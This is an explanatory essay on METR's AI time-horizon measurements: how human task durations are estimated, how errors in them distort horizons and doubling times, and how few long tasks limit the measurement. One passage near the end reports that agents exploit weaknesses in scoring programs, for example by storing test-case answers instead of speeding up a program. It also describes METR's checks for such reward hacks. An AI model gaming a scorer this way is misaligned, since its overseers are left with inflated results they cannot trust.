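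Errors this large mean that the longest estimates in a suite tend to be too high. If a suite had 100 tasks that really take four hours and ten that really take 16, METR's spread would put about ten of the four-hour tasks and five of the 16-hour tasks above 16 hours. Two-thirds of the tasks estimated at more than 16 hours would then really take four. METR thinks it has probably overestimated most of its longest tasks for this reason.

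### Quality-assurance runs and similar tasks

When Kwa and colleagues had to estimate a task's duration, they relied partly on the length of its quality-assurance run, in which someone had checked that the task was possible.

The big advantage of a quality-assurance run over an expert's judgement is that somebody did the work and ran into the obstacles. To use the run's length as an estimate, METR has to assume that the tester worked much like a baseliner would. The estimate will be too short if the tester helped write the task or knows the intended solution, and too long if the tester stops to repair a broken environment. For a 200-hour task, the run costs about as much as a baseline, so METR might as well give the task to a qualified newcomer and time it properly.

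Kwa and colleagues also used the measured durations of similar tasks. One of their experiments shows how risky this can be. In an HCAST task, people had to find a fact in a folder of documents, which took them 24 minutes. The researchers then made the file and folder names meaningless and stopped telling people which report to look in. The new version took 53 minutes, although an estimator could easily have treated the two as equivalent. (OpenAI's o1 did better on the harder version, succeeding 50% of the time instead of 34%.)

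Estimating a task's duration from similar tasks also carries over any bias in their durations. METR drops failed attempts, so estimates based on its measured durations will tend to be too short. This bias pushes in the opposite direction from the overestimation of the longest tasks, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Adding up timed parts

A researcher who cannot afford to time a whole task could split it into stages, time people on each stage and add up the results. This assumes that a long task is just a series of short ones, but METR deliberately looks for long tasks that are not. The sum leaves out the time people would spend working out what the stages are, fitting the pieces together and going back to correct early mistakes.

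Adding up the times for short pieces can also overestimate how long a single long task would take. Thirty-two 15-minute pieces add up to eight hours, but overhead such as reading instructions often takes up a quarter to three quarters of a task that short. That is two to six hours of overhead, most of which a single long task could avoid.

Adding METR's geometric means for each stage will give a total about 20% too short if a person's luck varies independently from stage to stage, because the total time will be close to the sum of the arithmetic means. Timing the stages separately also hides failures. If 80% of people succeed at each of five stages, and failures at different stages are unrelated, only 33% would get through all five.

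### Time bands and the SWE-bench Verified result

Estimating a time range is quicker than estimating an exact time, so it suits benchmarks with many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from large open-source projects, OpenAI paid annotators to sort the problems into four time ranges. The annotators estimated how long a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

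Kwa and colleagues reduced each band to the geometric mean of its two ends. They then checked the bands with seven baselines on six tasks.

| Annotators' band | Duration used in the analysis | Baseliners' times |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | None |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 to 3 hours on both tasks |
| Over 4 hours | 8 hours | None |

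The four easy tasks took a geometric mean of 33 minutes, more than eight times the duration used for them in the analysis, and only one took less than 15 minutes. The two longer tasks averaged 132 minutes, within 10% of the duration used for them.

With these durations, the time horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. From GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) to o1, the horizon rose from 8.6 to 39 minutes on METR's tasks, a little over two doublings, and from 1.2 to 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, between five and six doublings.

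Error in the annotators' bands could more than explain this difference. Suppose a model improves from solving half of the easiest tasks to solving half of those in the one-to-four-hour band. Its horizon doubles twice by the baseliners' times, from 33 to 132 minutes, but almost five times by the annotators' bands, from 3.9 to 120 minutes. A doubling time of 143 days would then appear to be about 58 days. However, the evidence for this error comes from six tasks, and AI companies may also have made unusually fast progress on a benchmark they cared about.

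The annotators' estimates may be correct for the engineer they assumed, who already knew the code, but METR's baseliners were new to it. If newcomers need an extra half-hour to learn the code, a four-minute fix takes more than eight times as long and a two-hour fix takes 25% longer. These figures are very close to what METR found. Errors that change with task length like this distort a trend much more than the errors ErnestScribbler tested on METR's data, which moved the doubling time by less than 10%.

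Another weakness of bands for long tasks is that the top band has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues assumed a limit of 16 hours, so they counted every task in that band as eight hours. If they had assumed 64 hours, each would have counted as 16 hours. The choice had little effect because the band held only three tasks, but it would have a large effect in a suite where most tasks take days.

### Estimates by language models

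*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) uses time estimates from four AI models because WeirdML's creator could not afford to time people on the benchmark's unusual machine learning problems. Each model received the task description, the computing set-up, examples of AI-written code that had reached different scores, and a profile of the person to imagine, a median AI researcher working alone without AI help. It then estimated how long that person would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%, on each of 17 tasks.

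The models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at them, the creator had guessed the times for three of the tasks. These guesses were about a third of the models' estimates at the 25% score and about an eighth at the 95% score. Nobody has timed people on the tasks, so neither set of estimates has been checked against measured times. The creator thinks the models overestimate at the high scores, because someone with weeks to work could find clever shortcuts, such as labelling the data by hand.

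This method works only if the models can estimate roughly how long such work takes people, and averaging their estimates helps only if their errors differ. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same errors.

The examples in the prompt could also bias the estimates. They were included partly to indicate how hard each score was to reach, but they came from AI models. If an estimator assumes that whatever AI finds hard must take people a long time, the "human" durations will partly measure AI difficulty. AI success would then fall consistently as the estimated durations rose, even if it had little relation to real human times. In the WeirdML data, the models' raw estimates produced more consistent success curves than estimates adjusted to match the creator's guesses. That could be a sign of this bias, or the creator's guesses could be wrong.

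### How many benchmarks rest on estimates

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon method to benchmarks that already had published AI scores. METR needed to know how long the tasks in each benchmark take humans, and it used whatever information it could find.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Source of human durations |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software fixes | Annotators' time bands |
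| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | One researcher's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes |
| Mock AIME | Mathematics contest | Exam time divided among the questions |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Self-driving | Distance, at an assumed 30 or 60 mph |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Mean of two experts' time annotations |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | One researcher's times on 28 problems |
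| OSWorld | Visual computer use | Length of demonstrations |
| WebArena | Web tasks | Published trace data |
| RLBench | Robot manipulation | Length of demonstrations |

The durations in the first five rows are estimates made without timing anyone on the benchmark's tasks. Three of the ten durations (LiveCodeBench, Mock AIME and MATH) depend on the experience of one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa.

The mathematics contest shows how much the assumptions can matter. Students get three hours for 15 questions. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which implies times from about 5 to 24 minutes. He then divided each time by the chance that a strong student would solve the question, which he put at 98% for the first and 10% for the last. The result is the average total time people would spend if they tried the question one after another until somebody solved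 it. For the last question, this is about four hours, which is longer than the exam.

AI results can sometimes cast doubt on an estimated duration. On LiveCodeBench, AI success fell much faster with human duration than it did on METR's own tasks. METR calculated that the two declines would match only if hard problems took people about 40 times as long as easy ones, whereas Kwa's rule of thumb puts the ratio at five. METR thought a ratio of 40 unlikely, so the difference probably lies partly in the tasks themselves. On Video-MME, the length of the video barely predicted AI success. METR pointed out that a person can skip through an hour-long video to answer one question, and it left the benchmark out of its main comparison.

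METR concluded that time horizons were growing exponentially or faster in every domain it examined. A commenter on Transformer, an AI news site, objects that this is weak support for the original trend, because many of the times are annotators' guesses and the benchmarks share too many sources of error. The objection is fair for the individual horizons, and METR itself calls the result from any single benchmark fairly noisy. But errors in guessed exam times are unlikely to match errors in measured video lengths. If Kwa is faster than most people, the horizons on his three benchmarks will be too short, but their doubling times will be about right.

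### From short tasks to tasks of several days

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that take less than a day. The tasks behind METR's factor of four include at most a handful of long ones, and the longest baselines in the SWE-bench check took under three hours.

Estimates may be better for longer tasks. If the delay that distorted the easiest SWE-bench band stays at half an hour, it would hardly matter over 40 hours. Errors can also cancel out. If an expert estimates 16 equal stages separately, each with METR's spread and with unrelated errors, the error in the total shrinks to a factor of roughly 1.5. METR also found no clear sign that the spread between baseliners, measured as a factor, changes with task length.

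An expert who underestimates one stage of a task because the code is unfamiliar will probably underestimate the other stages too, and those errors add up. Experts have also seen far fewer 200-hour projects than two-hour ones and have almost no measured long tasks for comparison. In the WeirdML estimates, the gap between the creator's estimates and the models' was widest at the highest scores, where the models' estimates reached weeks and months.

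An estimate of several days therefore seems like it should carry an uncertainty of at least a factor of four in either direction. For a task listed at 40 hours, the range is 10 to 160 hours, or from just over a day's work to a month's. The November 2026 suite, TH2, depends even more on such estimates, since METR ran formal baselines for only three of its tasks.

### Recording an estimate

A single number in a spreadsheet leaves out how a duration was estimated, who estimated it, the range and the evidence. A useful record would include all four, as in this invented example.

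| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person imagined | Skilled engineer, new to the code, no AI tools, working hours only |
| Method | Expert judgement, checked against a quality-assurance run |
| Estimators | Two engineers working separately; neither wrote the task |
| Central estimates | 30 and 55 hours; combined, 41 hours |
| 80% range | 10 to 160 hours |
| Evidence | Quality-assurance run of 26 hours by a staff member who knew the solution; one baseliner gave up after 22 hours |
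| Timing | Written before any agent attempted the task |

Estimators should first specify the person they imagine doing the task, because the SWE-bench annotators and METR's baseliners differed on this point. They should write down their estimates before seeing each other's answers or any AI results, and the record should keep both estimates, since a large disagreement warns that they may be unreliable. The record should also include failed attempts as evidence. If three qualified people each worked for eight hours without finishing, a median time of eight hours or less is unlikely, because the chance of all three needing longer would then be at most one in eight. Old estimates should also stay in the record, because the size of later revisions helps show how good the first estimates were. METR, for example, revised the human durations of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept when it moved to TH1.1.

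The last step is to time people on a random sample of the estimated tasks. With one successful baseline on each of ten tasks, METR could measure the average bias of its estimates to within a little over a factor of two. That would be enough to catch an error like the one in the easiest SWE-bench band, but narrowing the margin to a factor of 1.6 would take about 30 tasks.

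## How few long tasks limit the measurement

METR could not measure the strongest models precisely even if it knew exactly how long each task takes humans, because its suites contain few long tasks and the best agents already solve most of them.

### Which tasks locate the horizon

To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent sometimes fails. An agent that passes every ten-minute task might have a horizon of two hours or twenty hours. If METR knew the slope of the curve relating success to task length, the information each task gives about the horizon would be proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. This product is largest when p is 50%. A task that the agent passes 50% of the time would therefore give about as much information as four tasks that it passes 94% of the time, or 13 that it passes 98% of the time.

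*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), a critical forum post, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, and 98% of the time on the 82 tasks under four minutes. The post concludes that the 82 short tasks add almost no information about the model's horizon. That is slightly too strong, because failures on easy tasks also affect the slope, and the formula makes the 82 tasks worth about six that the model has an even chance of passing. But that is still little information from more than a third of the suite.

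METR can't make up for missing tasks by running the agent more often on the tasks it has. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs were independent, all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The runs have the same result 83% of the time, so extra runs mostly repeat the first result.

The estimate becomes unstable as an agent approaches a perfect score. For example, an invented suite might have ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. As in the earlier example, the agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles.

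| Tasks passed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 43 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 79 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 203 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No finite estimate |

Each extra pass lengthens the estimated horizon by a larger factor than the one before. With seven to nine passes, the estimate is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite, so it depends entirely on the assumption that success keeps falling at the same rate on longer tasks. With ten passes, the regression gives no finite estimate, because a longer horizon always makes ten passes more probable.

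METR's real suite has many shorter tasks that make the estimate more stable, but a single task can still change it substantially. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could change Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

When models become too capable for an ordinary benchmark, their scores visibly stop rising. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. On METR's suite, as Lee explains, the time-horizon estimate keeps rising, but the upper end of its uncertainty interval rises much faster.

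### How METR calculates its intervals

METR uses a bootstrap, which treats the suite as a random sample of the tasks METR could have written. The bootstrap simulates other possible suites by repeatedly drawing tasks from the real one.

The 228 tasks of TH1.1 belong to 79 families of similar tasks. METR simulates many suites by drawing families at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. In each suite, some families therefore appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. METR then draws tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task. It fits a success curve to each simulated suite and records the horizon. The 95% interval is the range left after dropping the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of these horizons. METR estimates that the whole analysis takes something like 300,000 curve fits, mostly for these intervals.

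Drawing whole families matters because an agent that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. If METR drew all the tasks separately, it would treat them as more independent than they are, and the intervals would be too narrow.

The upper end of the interval can be so high because some of the bootstrap's simulated suites contain no failures on long tasks to lower the estimated horizon. Suppose an agent fails long tasks in only three of the 79 families. About 5% of the simulated suites would contain none of those families. Since METR drops only the top 2.5% of results, the upper end of the interval would come from one of these suites. If the agent failed long tasks in five families instead, only 0.6% of the simulated suites would contain none of them.

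Two models can be easy to rank even when their intervals overlap. According to the critical forum post, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Sonnet was obviously more capable. LawrenceC, a METR employee, replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite and that differences between models are generally significant. Both models are tested on the same tasks, so an unusually hard suite would lower both horizons. METR was more cautious in its January note, where it described the error in comparisons as only "a bit smaller" and saw little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

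### From Opus 4.5 to the 16-hour warning

METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 when it moved from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026. The first two rows of the table show the effect on Claude Opus 4.5's results, and the third row shows results for that model's successor.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 4.4 |
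| Claude Opus 4.5, TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 5.5 |

The 17 additional long tasks nearly halved the upper limit for Opus 4.5. But when METR added Opus 4.6 to its results page on 20 February, about a month after the new suite, the model's interval was wider than any before it. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated durations above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten at least once but not reliably, and five never.

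With so little to hold the curve in place, choices that hardly affect other models moved this one by hours. METR's March note on modelling assumptions gives several examples:

- Until 3 March, METR's regression contained a penalty on steep curves, which it had included by mistake. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Becker's 14.5 hours is probably the estimate from before the correction.
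- When METR hid each task family in turn and predicted the results on it, the best predictions came from giving every model the same slope. With that shared slope, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is a little over eight hours.
- About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut that of Opus 4.6 from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min.

The fall in the last example came almost entirely from the five RE-Bench problems, all of which are public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimisation problems. If so, its 12-hour horizon is high in large part because five of the suite's 31 long tasks are optimisation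 problems.

The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 gives another reason to doubt its 50% horizon. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post about the pace of progress, noticed that the model was close to the existing trend at 80% success but far above it at 50%. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found that the 80% horizons of earlier models were a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons. The suite has far more tasks around 70 minutes than around 12 hours, so the commenters had reason to suspect noise in the longer estimate. However, the 80% horizon is biased too, because occasional failures on easy tasks shorten it and lengthen the 50% horizon.

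In April, LawrenceC wrote that Opus 4.6's real horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately with TH1.1. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current suite.

The suite therefore has a ceiling of 16 hours, the horizon above which it has too few unsolved tasks to give a reliable score. The ceiling is well below the length of the longest task, about 30 hours, because METR also needs to measure how the success rate falls below 50% on tasks longer than the horizon. With the slope in the invented example, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would still pass 35% of 32-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks, but TH1.1 has no tasks of either length. A score above the ceiling is still good evidence that a model is stronger than its predecessors, but it doesn't reliably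 show by how much.

### How the choice of tasks moves the trend

METR argued that an easy or hard task suite shifts every model's horizon in the same direction and so barely affects the doubling time. For TH1.1, which tested this argument, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1.

| Models released | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
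|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their old scores in both trends. These early models have a large influence on a line that covers six years.

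The later rows changed because horizons fell for the earliest models and rose for newer ones, which made the line steeper. The horizons of the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes. OpenAI's o3 rose by 29%, GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%.

METR attributes the shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to chance variation between runs. It had also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running agents, with Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, but this explains little of the change. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs, and each model's horizon differed by only a few minutes between them. It tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the new software cannot explain why that model's score fell.

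METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The pattern would make sense if the changes made tasks of a few minutes harder for AI and tasks of several hours easier, relative to how long people need. METR calls such a shift a natural result of updating the tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite an improvement overall, and many of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions or faulty scoring.

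The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how much the doubling time might change with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share 155 tasks, so the estimate should change less between them than it would with entirely new tasks, which makes the 34-day change more notable.

Five doublings would extend the time horizon from Opus 4.5's 5 h 20 min to about a month of human work. That would take about two years and three months at TH1's doubling time since 2023, but less than 15 months at TH1.1's doubling time since 2024. Most of this gap comes from the choice of starting year, and the rest from differences in the tasks.

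*METR Time Horizons* concluded that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but acknowledged that this might be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks. As a check, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not rely on human durations. Progress on that index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's task selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, but the index cannot show whether the doubling time is closer to 109 days or 89.

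### The "14 prompts" criticism

A month before TH1.1, a writer called shash42 argued on LessWrong that people were reading far too much into the trend. During 2025 the leading models' horizons had risen from about one hour to about four. According to *How to game the METR plot* (2025), TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range, and those 14 prompts had "ruled AI discourse". (By coincidence, TH1 also had 14 tasks of eight hours or more.)

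The post uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model passed about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity for safety reasons. If so, a policy about one subject lowered a score that people were treating as a measure of general ability.

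A company could also easily raise its models' scores deliberately. METR has published a short description of every HCAST task, so the company could train its models on similar problems. It might do so anyway because it wants to sell good coding agents. METR's comparison of public and private tasks could detect training on the published tasks themselves, but it does not rule out training on similar problems, which would help with the private tasks too.

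shash42's third argument was that the exponential trend followed almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. A METR employee replied, in a personal capacity, by replacing the logistic curve with a deliberately crude straight line, and the trend was still exponential. Another commenter assumed no overall curve and used only each model's results near a given task length. The intervals were wider, but the trend was similar. The METR employee's explanation was that task lengths in the suite are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, while models' overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

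That answers the claim about the curve, but it also shows how much converting scores to hours magnifies small differences. One commenter pointed out that Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the suite, GPT-5 scored 70% and o3 scored 66%. On TH1, those scores made Opus 4.5's horizon twice as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's. The five-percentage-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 is eight or nine tasks out of 170, if every task counts equally.

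The commenters also disagreed about the very short SWAA tasks. Without them, human duration explained 51% of the variation in how well models did on a task, down from 83%. One of the original study's authors replied that a drop is expected when the range of task lengths is narrower. If every task took 47 minutes, human duration could explain none of the variation, however well it predicted difficulty in general. METR had added the SWAA tasks to test the relationship over a wider range. The slope hardly changed without them, which supports this reply. But results on tasks of a few seconds can't show whether the relationship holds at four hours.

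METR largely agreed with the main point. An author of the original study listed the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. METR wrote in its January note that the suite's size had been fine originally but was becoming a problem because it lacked tasks longer than two hours. TH1.1 then showed how fragile the 2025 scores were. The clearest example was GPT-5, whose time horizon rose from 2 h 18 min to 3 h 34 min. The evidence for rapid growth over several years still held because it had never depended on those 14 tasks alone.

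### Why long tasks are hard to write

The critical forum post argued that the shortage of long tasks was easy to fix and that METR, which had money, should add tasks of 16 hours to five days. LawrenceC replied that long tasks are hard to make and that making them takes more than money.

METR needs a program that can check whether an agent has succeeded. This is fairly easy for a bug fix, but Lee points out that the goals of a real project often change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. A task writer can avoid these problems by specifying the result exactly, but that makes the task less like most long jobs.

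Any task that a program can score can also be used to train AI, and companies train their models on large numbers of such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. METR concluded in its January note that its own tasks have to be more realistic than the ones companies write for training, or they will overstate how well models do real work. METR's November suite, TH2, adds more open-ended tasks and much longer ones.

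Agents can also exploit weaknesses in a scoring program. An agent asked to make a program faster, for example, might store the answers to the test cases instead of improving the program. METR looks for such reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. The problem is probably worse on longer tasks, since a larger project gives the agent more places to find a shortcut. With only 31 long tasks, false successes from a faulty scoring program on just one of them could move a leading model's horizon by hours.

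Models may improve faster than METR can write tasks. METR tries to write tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. METR and the research group Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a set of tasks in which agents reimplement existing software. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task that Epoch believes would take a human engineer weeks. LawrenceC said that models had partly saturated MirrorCode while METR and Epoch were still developing it, and that its tasks were less representative than METR's existing ones. Cotra thinks agents may already have horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, so a suite of such tasks would give much higher scores than TH1.1.

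### Long projects that split into short ones

Cotra argues that longer projects are less likely to meet METR's requirement that a task be one coherent piece of work. Several people could hardly share an hour of debugging. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but work on one part keeps requiring changes to another. A month-long project may benefit from a written design and a list of separate jobs, and several people working in parallel would finish it sooner. Projects that take years of labour nearly always have to be divided.

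A single task occasionally takes many months, as when a mathematician spends a year on one conjecture. But Cotra suspects that most months-long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, METR will struggle to find 500-hour tasks that meet its definition, however much it pays.

Including divisible projects in a suite would change what the time horizon measures. Suppose a 200-hour project consists of ten independent 20-hour parts, and an agent completes each part 93% of the time. It would finish the project about half the time, so its horizon would be about 200 hours, although it had never done anything harder than a 20-hour task. If it could also recognise each failure and retry that part once, with the same chance of success, its horizon on such projects would rise to about 2,800 hours. Real retries would help less, since agents tend to fail the same task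 repeatedly. Even so, a small gain in reliability could look like a much larger gain in the length of work an agent can handle.

In the extreme version of this argument, Cotra writes, once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, they could together make progress on projects of any size, with some planning a project and assigning its parts to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people do better when they understand the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself take two months. Still, Cotra expects it to work for a surprisingly large share of software projects, because agents are cheap and will keep far more detailed records than people do. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring such projects by how long a team of people would take.

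All of METR's tasks up to January were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. In a January note, METR asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR had no tasks in which an agent exchanged messages with a person over several rounds, so its data could not distinguish between the two.

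## How errors in human durations reach the horizon and the doubling time

If every task in METR's suite took people half as long as METR recorded, every published horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right. Errors whose proportional size varies with task length do change the doubling time, and some can make steady progress look like an acceleration.

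### The same error on every task

Suppose every recorded duration is wrong by the same factor c:

recorded duration = c × true duration

If every human duration is recorded as c times its true value, the success curve shifts by the same factor and crosses 50% at c times the true horizon. For example, if two models have true horizons of 2 and 8 hours and c is 3, METR would record 6 and 24 hours. The second horizon is still four times the first, which is two doublings, so the doubling time D stays the same.

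The error does affect forecasts. If durations are twice as long as they should be, the trend line is one doubling too high, and models will reach any given horizon one doubling time later than it predicts. If durations are too long by a factor of c, the delay is D × log₂(c), where D is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues argued that even if their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, in under a decade agents would still be doing much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which is a delay of about 23 months at their doubling time of 207 days and about 14 months at the 131 days METR found in January 2026.

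### Errors that grow with task length

Errors may well be larger for long tasks than for short ones. A simple way to write this is

recorded duration = c × (true duration)^k

With durations in minutes, c is the error on a one-minute task. If k is above 1, durations become increasingly exaggerated as tasks get longer. If k is below 1, they become increasingly understated. The horizon is itself a duration, so it follows the same rule, and taking logarithms gives

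log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂(c) + k × log₂(true horizon)

Each time the true horizon doubles, the recorded one goes through k doublings. It does so in the same D days, and therefore

measured doubling time = D/k

The table assumes that one-minute tasks have the right duration (c = 1) and that the measured doubling time is 131 days.

| k | An 8-hour task goes down as | A 40-hour task goes down as | True doubling time |
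|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.3 hours | 18 hours | 118 days |
| 1 | 8 hours | 40 hours | 131 days |
| 1.1 | 15 hours | 87 hours | 144 days |
| 1.25 | 37 hours | 280 hours | 164 days |

In the third row, METR's estimate would more than double the length of a 40-hour task, but the doubling time would be only about 10% off. The effect is small because the error builds up over a very wide range of task lengths and the trend covers many doublings.

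The same error has a larger effect when the tasks span a narrow range of durations. On SWE-bench Verified, the baseliners' times for the easiest problems and the two-hour problems differed by two doublings, while the annotators' estimates differed by almost five, which makes k about 2.5. Kwa and colleagues suspected that an error of this kind caused the benchmark's short doubling time.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that METR's measured and estimated durations may be wrong in opposite directions, which could give METR's own suite a k above 1. Measured durations are probably too short, because METR drops failed attempts and stops paying after eight hours, while estimates may be too long. The contributor had to recruit someone to test their task, and METR paid them both more if the tester reported more hours. Nobody completed the task under baseline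 conditions, so its estimated duration came mainly from those reported hours. The contributor trusts the tester but distrusts the incentive, and points out that METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Since estimates are most common among the longest tasks, the two errors together would make progress look too fast.

The contributor then refitted the trend without the estimated tasks, and it barely changed. One explanation in the post is that METR corrected well for the exaggeration. Another is that agents failed nearly all the estimated tasks. An agent with a horizon of under an hour will fail whether the task takes a human ten hours or twenty, so the exact length hardly affects the fit. The contributor warned that this might not hold for the next year's agents, and by 2026 the leading models were passing many of these tasks.

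In reply, one of the original study's authors said the team was most confident that the trend was exponential, then in the doubling time, then in the exact horizons, and least confident that the results applied to real software work. The algebra supports the order of the first three, at least as long as errors change slowly with task length.

### When only the long tasks are wrong

METR's errors may change abruptly with task length, because its evidence about durations becomes much weaker at around eight hours. Suppose the leading horizon really grows from 4 to 32 hours in a year, doubling every four months. Suppose also that METR records every task of eight hours or more as twice its true length, and records shorter tasks correctly.

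| Month | True horizon | Recorded horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| 8 | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 12 | 32 hours | 64 hours |

The recorded horizon doubles four times in the year, or once every three months on average. But all the extra growth comes in the first four months, when the horizon enters the range of tasks with exaggerated durations. After that it doubles every four months again and stays at twice the true level. In practice the change would be more gradual, because each model's curve depends on tasks of every length.

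In month 4, this chart would show progress running at twice its previous speed, and extrapolating that rate would give a badly wrong forecast. Two years later, the chart would show only a small step in an otherwise steady line. If METR instead recorded durations that were too short for long tasks, the trend would appear to slow just as models reached those tasks, which could hide a real acceleration.

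This is a poor explanation for the faster progress METR found from 2024, because the leading models then had horizons well under an hour. It is a better reason for caution about any change in the pace of progress in 2026, when horizons reached the part of the suite where most durations are estimates.

### Random errors and the success curve

Unlike the errors discussed so far, which shift all tasks of the same length in the same direction, random errors make some tasks look too long and others too short. The tasks recorded as long then include some easier ones, and the tasks recorded as short include some harder ones. This raises an agent's success rate on tasks recorded as long and lowers it on tasks recorded as short, which flattens the fitted success curve.

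Statisticians have a standard approximation for the size of this effect. If tasks are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale near the horizon,

measured slope ≈ β / √(1 + 0.39 β²s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the errors, counted in doublings. For METR's estimated durations, s is about 1.5. The invented agent in the first section had a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. If all its tasks had estimated durations, the measured slope would fall to about 0.52. The 50% horizon would stay where it was, but the 80% horizon would fall from 26 minutes to 20, because a flatter curve needs more room to get from 80% down to 50%.

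The 50% horizon is reliable only when it falls in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, where overestimated and underestimated durations roughly balance. The longest estimates tend to be too high, so they tend to inflate the measured horizon of a model whose horizon is close to them. Random errors can therefore bend the horizon trend upwards, much as systematic overestimates of long tasks would, even if the estimators are unbiased.

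In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR tested in two ways how much errors in human durations matter. The simpler test capped every task at eight hours, because METR is fairly sure that several tasks take at least that long. The cap shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and affected older models less. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which METR took as a sign that the result did not depend on long tasks with grossly overestimated durations. That is reasonable, although with the cap in place, any horizon above eight hours is extrapolated beyond the longest task in the data.

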